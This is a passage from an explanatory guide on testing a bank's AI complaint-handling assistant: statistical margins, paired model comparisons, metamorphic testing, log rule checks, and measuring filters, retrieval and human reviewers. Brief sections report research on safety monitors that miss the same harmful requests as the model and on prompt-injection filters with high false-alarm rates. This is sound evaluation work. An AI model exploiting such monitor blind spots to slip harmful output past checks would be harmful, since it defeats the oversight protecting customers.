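Clustering matters most for serious errors. If the assistant's false statements come from misreading particular policy clauses, 598 letters without a false statement that depend on the same 20 clauses count as closer to 20 tests than 598. The bank should spread its letters over as many clauses as it can, roughly in proportion to how often customers' complaints raise them.

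### This year's complaints and next month's

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two things a score of 94% can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in it.

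Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different margins of error even when the score is the same. In the example with five runs of 500 complaints, the margin for benchmark accuracy is 0.6 points, because the only uncertainty comes from the assistant's answers changing between runs. For generalized accuracy it is 1.7 points, because the choice of complaints adds uncertainty too. The bank needs the larger margin because it will use the assistant on new complaints. A tester who reports the smaller margin without saying which accuracy it applies to can make a difference between two vendors look more certain than it is. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

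Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this statistical method assigns each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and sets the log-odds of a right answer to the ability minus the difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, so it can estimate how a language model would do on new questions, which is its generalized accuracy. They applied it to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the ordinary averages, but the intervals were narrower. The method requires extra assumptions about the data, which a tester can check only in part.

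The technique also distinguishes inconsistency in a model's answers from differences in difficulty between questions. A set of models averaged about 83% on two of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Difficulty varied more on the table task, where some questions were much harder than others, while the models were more likely to change their answers to the same question on the argument task. Sending hard complaints to staff would help a bank if difficulty is uneven, but it would not help much if the assistant is unreliable on all complaints.

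The bank can average the runs for each complaint and calculate the margin from those averages. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, so the bank probably doesn't need a mixed model to approve one assistant. Neither kind of accuracy covers complaints unlike the ones in the sample, such as those that might follow a payments outage next month.

### Comparing two models on the same complaints

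Suppose a second vendor's model correctly sorts 455 (91%) of the same 500 complaints. Its interval runs from 88.2% to 93.2% and overlaps the first model's. If the bank treated the results as two separate samples, a standard test would give a p-value of 0.07, and the bank could not clearly tell which model was better.

But both models read the same complaints, and the bank can use that. Suppose both were right on 445 and both wrong on 20. The first model alone was right on 25, and the second alone on 10. McNemar's test uses only those 35 disagreements, because the complaints on which both did equally well contain no information about which model is better. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the version for larger samples:

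χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement. Here it is 14²/35, or 5.6. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the p-value is about 0.02. The first model is better at sorting, by 3 points in this sample and by somewhere between 0.6 and 5.3 points in general.

When there are few disagreements, the bank should use the exact version of the test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with 20 items, in which a new method fixed 8 of the old one's mistakes and introduced 1 of its own. A fair coin tossed nine times splits at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time. So 20 items can be enough to detect a very large improvement, but not to measure its size well.

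The two simulation studies disagree about how to calculate the interval around the difference. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account. Arawjo found that an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster, and that the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 cases. The range given above, 0.6 to 5.3 points, comes from Bonett and Price's formula, which seems the safer choice for a set of 500 cases.

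Repeated runs help more when comparing two models than when measuring a single score. Hard complaints tend to be hard for both models, so much of the data variance cancels out. Most of what remains is usually the models' own inconsistency from run to run, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found across several benchmarks, so averaging a few runs can reveal differences that one run would miss.

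Serious errors are too rare for the bank to compare two good models this way. The exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. If one vendor's model made five serious errors in 1,000 letters and the other made none, the bank couldn't rule out luck.

### Results for each category

The bank's rule is to hold back any category in which the assistant does worse than staff, so it needs an interval for each category. A random sample of 500 would contain only about 20 fraud cases. If the assistant got 14 of them right, the interval would run from 48% to 85%, which is too wide to be of much use. With 140 right out of 200, as in the earlier example, the interval runs from 63% to 76%, which is narrow enough for the bank to see that the assistant is clearly bad at fraud and act on it.

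The categories where the assistant did well are harder to judge. It sorted 190 of 200 card complaints correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 91.0% to 97.3% for its accuracy. If staff get 92% of those complaints right, the bank can't yet conclude that the assistant is at least as good. The bank is also checking six categories, each with its own interval. If the intervals were independent, there would be a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one missed its true value. Šidák's correction, which Arawjo recommends for groups of comparisons on small samples, widens each to a 99.1% interval so that all six contain their true values 95% of the time.

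For the total, the bank has to carry the weights into the margin. If group k has a share W(k) of real traffic, an accuracy of a(k) and n(k) test complaints, the standard error of the weighted score is

√( Σₖ W(k)² × a(k) × (1 − a(k)) / n(k) )

In the earlier example this is 0.86 points, so the weighted score of 91.8% has an interval of about 90.1% to 93.5%. The assistant only just meets the 90% limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from card payments and transfers, which make up 60% of traffic. The bank would narrow the interval fastest by adding complaints from those categories to the test.

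If staff get 92% of card complaints right and the assistant's true accuracy is 95%, the bank needs about 570 card complaints for a four-in-five chance of showing that the assistant is more accurate, and more with Šidák's correction. Doing that for all six categories would take over 3,400 complaints, each labelled by two experts. A bank that can't get that many complaints labelled could start with the two or three busiest categories and leave the rest with staff.

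## Testing without reference answers

The bank's experts have labelled 1,200 complaints, which is 2.4% of one month's traffic. Each new label takes two experts' time, so most of what customers write will never have a reference answer. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of checking whether an output is right. But the bank can often tell that two outputs can't both be right, even if it doesn't know which one is wrong. If the assistant files a complaint under fees but files the same complaint with a spelling mistake under loans, at least one answer is wrong unless both categories are acceptable.

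In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a controlled way, runs both versions and checks whether the outputs relate as they should. The technique dates from 1998. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine it with language models. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues popularised a similar approach for language software with CheckList. Working only from inputs and outputs, they used it to find faults in Microsoft, Google and Amazon products that rate how positive a text is. Testers still use two of their terms. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, and a directional test makes one that should affect it in a known way.

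### Changes that should and should not affect the answer

For an invariance test, the bank can reword a complaint, add typing mistakes, insert a sentence about the customer's holiday or change her name. The category and the customer's rights should stay the same. Changing only the name also tests for bias, because the refund policy is the same for Emily Clarke and Fatima Hussain.

The two letters will differ in wording even if nothing is wrong, so the bank compares the facts in them, such as whether the customer can claim and by what date. Software that compares whole texts for similarity raises false alarms. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used such software in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, and 31% of the false alarms in their question-answering tests occurred because it failed to match equivalent answers, such as two ways of saying "unknown".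 They also collected 191 kinds of metamorphic test from earlier papers, and their free tool, described in *LLMORPH* (2026), runs 36 of them.

For a directional test, the bank can move every date in a complaint *d* days later. The letter should then satisfy

new claim date = old claim date + *d*

An assistant that copied a date from an example in its prompt would fail this test, but one that applied last year's 30-day limit would pass, because its wrong date would also move by *d* days. To catch that error, the bank can use two versions of a complaint, one reporting the payment after 59 days, which is within the current limit, and one reporting it after 61 days, which is too late. An assistant with a 30-day limit would tell both customers that they were too late. The bank needs only one fact from its policy for this test, the current limit, and can run the test on every disputed payment on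 file.

### When a rewording changes the right answer

The bank will probably have a language model write the rewordings, and some rewordings will change the meaning. "A payment I don't recognise" might become "a payment I never authorised", which turns a question about an unfamiliar shop name into a fraud report. The assistant would then be right to change the category, but the test would wrongly count the change as an error.

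Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open-weight models, and 18% of the tests failed. When they checked 967 of the failures by hand, only 62% were real faults. False alarms most often came from changing the input too much or too little. For example, a change meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". Repeating a test doesn't expose this problem, because 46% of the false alarms from altered inputs recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults.

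Somebody therefore has to check the rewordings. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepted a change only if it kept the right answer and all the information needed to find it. An LLM judge checked 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled 35 examples of each of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. The crucial information survived in 99.8% of cases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a simpler check, in which three annotators rated whether the two prompts in each pair set the same task. Checking each kind of change separately is useful because one can be faulty while the rest work. Separate checks by its developers revealed two defects in *perturber* (2026), a service that offers 68 standard changes.

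If the bank's experts read 100 rewordings and find none that changes the right answer, then by the 3/n rule up to 3% of all the rewordings could still change it, or 36 in a set of 1,200. The experts should therefore also read every complaint whose category changes in the test.

### 300 complaints in five wordings

Suppose the bank draws 300 unlabelled complaints at random and has a model write four new versions of each: a formal one, a short one, one typed hastily on a phone and one with an irrelevant detail. The bank tells the model to avoid adding negations, because a misplaced "not" can reverse the meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses the same instruction. The assistant then sorts all 1,500 texts.

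It puts 264 complaints in the same category every time and changes its answer on 36. Experts read the 36 and find that in six of them, a single rewording had changed the meaning and caused the difference. The bank discards those six rewordings, which leaves 1,494 texts:

| Result | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Same category in every wording | 270 |
| One wording in a different category | 20 |
| Two wordings in a different category | 10 |

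The category changes for 30 of the 300 complaints, or 10%. The 95% interval, calculated over complaints rather than texts, is 7.1% to 13.9%. If each complaint has only one right category, at least 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 of the 1,494 answers must be wrong. Without labelling any complaints, the bank has therefore learned that the assistant's accuracy on these texts is at most 97.3%.

Some of these changes would have happened without any rewording, because a vendor's model can give different answers to the same input. The bank therefore also sends each original complaint five times. Suppose 12 complaints (4%) change category, eight of which also changed when reworded. That leaves 22 that changed only when reworded and four that changed only when repeated. McNemar's test gives 17²/26, or 11.1, which is clearly significant, so rewording has an effect beyond the variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues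 ran each input only once, and they acknowledge that their results can't separate the effect of rewording from that variation.

Many of the 30 complaints may fit two categories, such as a complaint about the fee on a fraudulent transfer, so a 10% rate of change isn't a reason to reject the assistant. The bank can clarify its category definitions in the prompt and repeat the test with new complaints.

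### Consistently wrong answers

An assistant that filed every complaint under card payments would pass every invariance test on sorting but be right only 35% of the time. One that always applied the outdated 30-day limit would also be perfectly consistent.

Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens by using questions that already had reference answers. In about 27% of their tests, the model answered the original question wrongly but still passed. In another 10%, it answered wrongly and failed, so the tests missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. In a further 11%, the model answered the original question correctly but failed the test. Many of those failures probably come from wrong answers to the changed version, which the reference answers alone wouldn't have exposed. The models were older, so the proportions may differ today, but invariance tests can't replace the bank's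 labelled complaints.

### How steady recent models are

Typing mistakes seem to reduce accuracy more than paraphrases do. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest loss from each group of changes. Changes to letters, words and spacing lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points. The paraphrases may have been too easy, since GPT-4o wrote them and could have tidied the language. The bank should therefore model its rewordings on how its customers write. In a test of three word-level changes, having Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

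Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring that rejects correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found the models steadier than earlier work had suggested. This objection matters for the bank's letters but much less for its sorting test, where the assistant must choose one of six fixed labels. Some studies find no clear effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), for example, reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded prompts.

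An average can also hide changes that cancel out. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing lowered two small models' accuracy by 6 to 10 points overall but also corrected some of their wrong answers. The bank should therefore report both the change in accuracy and the share of complaints whose category changes.

Rewording the prompt can also change a model's answers. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label whether work tasks were exposed to automation, then repeated the labeling for 1,000 tasks with three rewordings of the system prompt. 84% to 89% of the new labels matched the originals. The bank should test the exact prompt it plans to use and retest after editing it.

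The widest study of reliability concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. They ran each task five times, and also tried five rewordings that imitated casual typing. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

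(2*p* − 1)²

This score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by its original accuracy, capped at 1.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87 and prompt robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. With a robustness score of 0.76, an agent that solved 80% of the original tasks would solve about 61% of the reworded ones. Consistency scores are only useful alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent solved 17% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than an agent that solved 71%.

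Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose steadily. Most agents performed well when the researchers made tool calls fail at random, but many had trouble with reworded instructions. Results also depend on the task. Princeton University's *Agent*, the tracker's page for GPT-5.5, gives a combined consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so a bank can't assume either figure applies to its complaints.

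The researchers also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. On the customer-service tasks, most agents' ratings predicted success no better than chance, and only those from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The bank shouldn't use the assistant's confidence to decide which letters need careful review unless it has tested those ratings on labelled cases.

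### Comparing two vendors' models

The bank can also send the same complaints to two vendors' models and have experts read the complaints for which the models' outputs differ. Zhou mentions this technique, called differential testing, alongside metamorphic testing.

Suppose the bank gives 5,000 unlabelled complaints to the two models that sorted 94% and 91% of 500 labelled complaints correctly. At the same rates, only the first model is right on 250, only the second is right on 100, and both are wrong on 200. If they choose the same wrong category for half of those 200, they disagree on 450 complaints in total. By reading these 450, or 9% of the set, experts would find 200 of the first model's 300 errors.

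The 9% disagreement rate sets a minimum on the two models' error rates, even before anyone reads the disputed complaints. If each complaint has one right category, at least one model must be wrong each time they disagree. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 9%, so at least one model is wrong 4.5% of the time or more.

The first model's other 100 errors are among the 4,550 complaints on which the models agree. Shared errors are likely if both models misread the same ambiguous sentence, or if the bank's document search gives both last year's policy. Experts should therefore also read a random sample of the agreements. At this rate, they would find about seven errors in a sample of 300.

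### Checking logs against rules

Some rules apply to every complaint, including those no expert has read. A simple program can check that no search query contains an account number and that no letter gives a claim date earlier than the payment. Rules about the order of events are harder to check. For example, the assistant must retrieve the current policy before it quotes a deadline, and every fraud report must reach the fraud team.

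Alamdari and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The rule about fraud reports becomes

□(fraud report → ◇ fraud team notified)

A language model reads the log and labels the events, for example as "fraud report". An ordinary program then applies the formula to the sequence of labels and reports whether the rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. In experiments, language models used alone became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. Small models that only labelled events, combined with the formal logic, matched or beat leading models that evaluated the whole log.

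The word "eventually" leaves a loophole, since a fraud report that has waited a year could still reach the fraud team tomorrow. The bank should set a time limit, such as one working day. It also has to check the event labels against experts' labels, because the logic will give the wrong result if the model misses a fraud report.

Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check complete records of the customer-service tasks against rules that required agents to verify identity, avoid unauthorised changes and charge the right amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The rules needed careful exceptions. For example, an agent did not break a rule by refusing a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. The researchers list their reliance on a model for these checks as a limitation.

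A rule can catch an error even if the assistant makes it every time. If the bank requires every claim date to fall 60 days after the payment, a program will flag every letter that uses the old 30-day limit. The bank has to update the rule whenever the policy changes, or the program will flag correct letters.

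## Testing the filters, document search and human review around the model

The vendor's model writes each letter from passages supplied by document search, and an output filter and a reviewer then check the draft. The bank tests the whole chain because customers receive its final output. It also tests each part, because an overall score doesn't show which part to repair and one part can hide another's errors. If reviewers catch most of the false refund deadlines, the bank could fail to notice a broken search for months, until a busy week when reviewers read faster and miss more errors.

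The bank can't calculate the overall error rate by multiplying the parts' error rates, because the parts may miss the same errors. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a serious error, a filter catches half of those errors and reviewers on their own would catch 60%. If the two miss errors independently, 0.2% of letters go out with a serious error (1% × 0.5 × 0.4). If the reviewers would have caught everything the filter catches, the figure is 0.4% and the filter adds no protection. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found a similar overlap between models and filters. The harmful requests that a model answered were largely the ones that all the filters missed too.

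### Replaying a failed case

To find out why the letter gave a customer 30 days to claim instead of 60, the bank reruns the same complaint with only one component changed. For example, it might put the current policy clause into the prompt by hand. If the new letter gives 60 days, the search was at fault. If it still gives 30, the bank should look at the model or the prompt. Payzun and colleagues list other such changes, such as switching the search off, swapping the model version or replacing a tool's output with a fixed one. They add that a weak model may need a new prompt or a replacement, while a tool failure may call for tighter permissions or human approval.

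One replay isn't enough, because the model's answers vary. If the original set-up gets the deadline wrong in all five runs and the changed one gets it right in all five, a split that clean would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the original was wrong in only one of five runs, five correct runs after the change are weak evidence of improvement, since the original set-up would get five in a row right about a third of the time.

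Some failures have more than one cause. If the search supplied both last year's policy and this year's, deleting the old document would correct the letter, and using a better model might too. The bank should record both causes and delete the document, which also prevents the same error in other letters on the subject.

When the assistant declines a complaint, replaying it with the filter switched off in a test environment also shows whether the filter or the model declined it. A filter can be credited with many more refusals than it made. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) takes its title from the share of refusals credited to a filter that actually came from it.

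### Hit rates, false alarms and rare complaints

A filter's hit rate, or recall, is the share of texts it stops out of those it should stop. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it stops.

Suppose 100 of the bank's 50,000 monthly complaints contain threats against staff and should go straight to the security team. A filter with a 90% hit rate flags 90 of them. With a false alarm rate of 2%, it also flags 998 of the 49,900 harmless complaints. That makes 1,088 flags, of which only 90, or 8%, are right. In general, if a share π of complaints should be stopped, the hit rate is H and the false alarm rate is F, then

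share of flags that are right = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

Because π is only 0.2%, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the hit rate. A perfect hit rate would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.18%.

Whether 998 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged complaints. If a member of staff spends two minutes on each one, the reviews take about 33 hours a month. If the filter silently blocks them instead, 998 customers a month get no answer.

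Many filters let the deployer set the confidence threshold for flagging a text. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that a lower threshold catches more but may raise more false alarms. Suppose a higher threshold gives the bank's filter a 75% hit rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate. It would then miss 15 more threats a month and raise about 750 fewer false alarms. The bank might accept that trade-off for rude language but probably not for threats.

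The bank can measure false alarms on a random sample of its own complaints, since nearly all are harmless. If the filter wrongly flags 20 of 1,000, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate is 1.3% to 3.1%, or roughly 650 to 1,530 false alarms a month. A random 1,000 would contain only about two threats, so the bank has to collect real threats from past months to measure the hit rate. If the filter catches 90 of 100, the 95% interval for the hit rate is 83% to 94%.

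It can gather these figures before launch by running the filter in shadow mode, where it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe how Uber does this with the filter on its customer-facing assistants. They warn that neither the share of messages a filter blocks nor the rate at which a new version disagrees with the old one is an error rate. To find the error rate, someone has to label a sample of the flagged messages and a sample of the rest.

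### How often filters flag harmless business text

Published measurements vary too widely for the bank to adopt any of them. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that looks for fraud, bullying and other harms in messages. A company hired by the vendor commissioned and paid for the study. On English text, the service flagged 85% to 94% of harmful messages, depending on the category, and 0% to 4.3% of harmless ones. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in the three categories that had false alarms. The other three had none, but each was tested on fewer than 120 harmless messages, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.2%.

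Those harmless messages were deliberately difficult. They included genuine bank warnings and near-copies of scams with the harmful part removed, so ordinary traffic would probably set off fewer false alarms. But language models wrote all the test messages, and the service caught only 68% of the harmful ones from a model family that had supplied a small control group.

Two more of Tuzhykov's results are directly relevant to a bank. The service caught 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of reports from third parties, such as a son writing that somebody is defrauding his mother. The service has special settings for such reports, which this test didn't use. In the gambling category, the service's risk scores separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, yet it recommended no action on 14% of the harmful ones. The fault was in the rule that turns a score into an action, which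 is much easier to change than a model.

General-purpose filters can miss financial harms almost entirely. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on text about fraud, insider trading, money laundering and similar subjects. Amazon's Bedrock filter caught 53% of the harmful text, OpenAI's two moderation services caught 0% and 9%, and Microsoft's Azure filter caught none. Amazon's scores imply that it also flagged about 12% of the harmless text, which resembled the harmful text. Microsoft's standard filters target other harms, such as hate and violence, which helps explain its result. They may catch those harms well, but a bank shouldn't count them as protection against bad financial advice. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of hate speech detection in five commercial services, also found both missed harmful text and wrongly flagged harmless text.

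Extending a filter to cover financial risks can make it flag too many legitimate queries to be usable. For *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), subject experts wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no filter should stop. With their standard instructions, four openly available filters flagged at most 0.5% of these queries but caught only 7% to 22% of harmful ones. After the researchers added financial risks to the instructions, one filter caught 35% of harmful queries, up from 10%, but it also flagged 33% of the ordinary queries, up from zero.

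Uber had a milder version of the same problem. In tests, a filter with a list of permitted requests wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. Adding a list of forbidden requests cut the share of bad messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0% but raised false blocks to 8.2%. Pal and colleagues report that false blocks were below 1% in live use. The filter also blocked 92% of messages that combined a legitimate request with one outside the assistant's job. Uber may want that, but the customer who complains about a loan fee and asks in passing about consolidating her debts still needs an answer about the fee.

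Even a low false-alarm rate affects many messages in real traffic. Versions of a new filter described in *PGuard* (2026) stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless real-world queries on average. At the bank, that would be between 1,850 and 2,500 complaints a month.

False alarms also become more likely when a system screens more than the customer's message. If the bank checks the complaint, five retrieved passages and the draft, and each check has an independent 2% false alarm rate, at least one goes off for 13% of complaints. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen open filters that look for suspicious instructions in the text that an assistant's tools return. On harmless tool outputs, their false alarm rates ran from zero to over 90%. One filter flagged a bank's message confirming a password change. Another flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30% of tool outputs from simulated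 office, travel and banking tasks, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks. The bank therefore has to test each filter on the kind of text it will screen, because a good result on customers' emails is weak evidence of how the filter will perform on database records.

The output needs its own test even if every input is harmless. For *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three financial experts labeled 1,020 question-and-answer pairs against Chinese financial regulations. In 2.9% of the pairs, a compliant question got an answer that broke the rules. A filter that read only the questions could not have caught any of those answers. The figure doesn't predict a bank's rate, because most of the questions were deliberately problematic.

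### Whether the search found the right passage

For document search, the bank needs two scores. One is the share of complaints for which the search supplied the right passage. The other is the share of letters that follow from the passages supplied, whether or not those were the right passages.

The first score is easy to automate because the experts' lists already cite the policy clause behind each requirement. A program can check whether the passages include the current version of that clause. If a letter needs two clauses, such as the 60-day limit and an exception to it, the program should count the search as successful only if it found both. For the second score, an expert or a tested LLM judge compares the letter with the passages.

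Suppose the bank runs 500 complaints that the policy does answer:

| | Letter follows from the passages | Letter doesn't follow from them |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage found | 437: correct | 23: the model misread or ignored the policy |
| Right passage missing | 30: faithful to the wrong text | 10: unsupported, right only by luck |

The search succeeded on 460 complaints (92%), and 467 letters (93%) follow from their passages, but only 437 letters (87%) are soundly correct. A test that scored only faithfulness would count the 30 letters in the bottom left as successes.

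The table also shows that the bank should fix the search first. If the search never missed, and the model read the extra passages as well as it reads the others, 475 letters would be correct. If the model never misread a passage but the search stayed as it is, 460 would be. To improve the search, the bank might index the policies in smaller sections, delete old versions or supply ten passages instead of five. Supplying more passages raises the chance of including the right one but also brings in more clauses that resemble it, so the bank has to recalculate both scores after the change.

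Payzun and colleagues describe the typical faults from their own work. A search can return documents that are close in meaning to the query but irrelevant, and the model then writes a confident answer that they don't support. The search can also return the right document, but the model leaves a key condition out of its answer. The bank can test for such omissions with complaints to which an exception applies, because a letter that quotes only the general rule will then be wrong.

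A filter can discard relevant passages that the search correctly found. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages, mostly ones with language resembling instructions. A bank's policy manual consists largely of instructions to staff. If a filter dropped the needed passage 5.7% of the time, the search's success rate would fall from 92% to about 87%, and the drop would look like a search problem until somebody reran the cases with the filter off.

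### How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers read every draft letter, but a count of the errors they correct leaves out the ones they miss. To measure how many they miss, the bank has to know which drafts contain errors. As in the test of the LLM judge, experts can plant one error in each of a set of good drafts and slip them into the normal queue. The reviewers know that the bank does this but not which drafts it has altered, and software holds back any altered draft that a reviewer approves.

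If 1% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of them, then 0.4% of letters go out with a serious error, which affects 200 customers a month. If the 60% is an estimate from reviewers catching 60 of 100 planted errors, the interval for the catch rate runs from 50% to 69%, so between 0.31% and 0.50% of letters would contain a serious error. The bank should also count how often reviewers "correct" a draft that was right.

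The result depends heavily on which errors the experts plant. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors, such as a promise of $10,000 in compensation, and 30% of plausible ones, such as "30 days" in place of "60 days". A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 60%. If four-fifths of the assistant's real errors are plausible, reviewers catch only 42% of all its errors, and 0.58% of letters go out wrong instead of the 0.4% implied by the test. The bank should therefore plant errors that the assistant has made in earlier tests, in the proportions in which it made them.

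Reviewers miss plausible errors because reading the letter alone doesn't reveal them. A reviewer will notice a rude sentence or a wrong name but has to open the policy to find out that the limit is 60 days. At one minute a letter, review takes 833 hours a month, and few reviewers will look up a clause in a minute. At five minutes a letter, it takes almost 4,200 hours a month, which may cost more than the assistant saves.

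Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Planting many errors may therefore keep reviewers more alert than usual and inflate the share they catch, so the bank should add only a few each week.

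People also rely on a machine's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. Checking a letter against a written policy is a different task, and probably an easier one for a reviewer who opens the policy, so the bank shouldn't assume its reviewers would have the same error rates.

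The bank can test whether its reviewers catch more errors when they read the complaint and the policy before the draft. One group of reviewers works as usual. The other reads both documents first and writes down the claim date before opening the draft. If the first group catches 60 of 100 planted errors and the second catches 80, the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and the bank can weigh the extra review time against about 100 fewer false letters a month.

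### Escalation, fallback, time-outs and logs

In the search example, the assistant wrote a letter for all 40 complaints whose policy passage was missing, when it should have passed them to staff. The bank tests this escalation with the complaints its experts marked "unanswerable" and with others in which the evidence is missing or contradictory. It measures the same two rates as for a filter. If 5% of complaints need a person, and the assistant escalates 80% of those and 4% of the rest, staff receive 3,900 escalated complaints a month, including 1,900 that didn't need a person.

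When the vendor's service is down, many systems switch to another model. The bank has to run its full test set on that backup model separately, because the monthly average error rate can stay within the bank's limit even if one day is much worse. Suppose the main model makes serious errors in 0.4% of drafts, the backup makes them in 2%, and the backup writes 3% of the month's drafts. The average is 0.45%, which is within the limit. But in a day-long outage, the backup writes about 1,670 drafts and makes about 33 serious errors, compared with the usual seven. Since a complaint can usually wait a day, holding the queue may be safer than using the backup.

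The bank should count calls that time out as failures in its scores. If the assistant sorts 451 of 500 complaints correctly and times out on 20, its accuracy is 90.2%, but leaving out the time-outs would raise the figure to 94.0%. The bank should also make the filter fail on purpose in a test environment and count how many unfiltered drafts move on to the next step. Long inputs can also go unfiltered. To keep its filter fast, Uber rejects messages above a maximum length before the filter reads them, and these make up 2.1% of its traffic. At the bank, such a limit would reject the four-page letters, so the test set has to include some to check that each one reaches a person.

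Testers can explain a failure later only if the system kept a record of it. Payzun and colleagues recommend logging the prompt or its identifier, the retrieved passages, model and data versions, tool calls, errors, response times and any use of the fallback. The log should also include the filter's version. Tuteliq released new versions almost daily during Tuzhykov's study, and even within one version, 3.2% of messages got a different decision in at least one of three identical runs.

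Logs of customers' complaints create a privacy risk, and Zhou counts keeping sensitive prompts beyond the authorised period as a failure to test for. Uber keeps raw text out of its routine metrics and stores only limited, access-controlled samples for a set time. The bank needs to keep somewhat more, because it must be able to replay a disputed letter. It can check whether its logs are good enough by picking twenty of last month's letters at random and trying to rebuild the exact model call behind each one.

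## What independent tests of vendor products have found

The bank can run all of these tests itself once it has a vendor's model, but before it signs a contract, it often has little more than the vendor's claims about how well the product works. Outsiders have sometimes checked such claims against known answers, most thoroughly in law. They often measured much higher error rates than the vendors' statements had suggested, partly because they and the vendors were counting different things.

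### Legal research tools in 2024

Lawyers can ask an AI research tool a question and get an answer with citations. In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said that document search had reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

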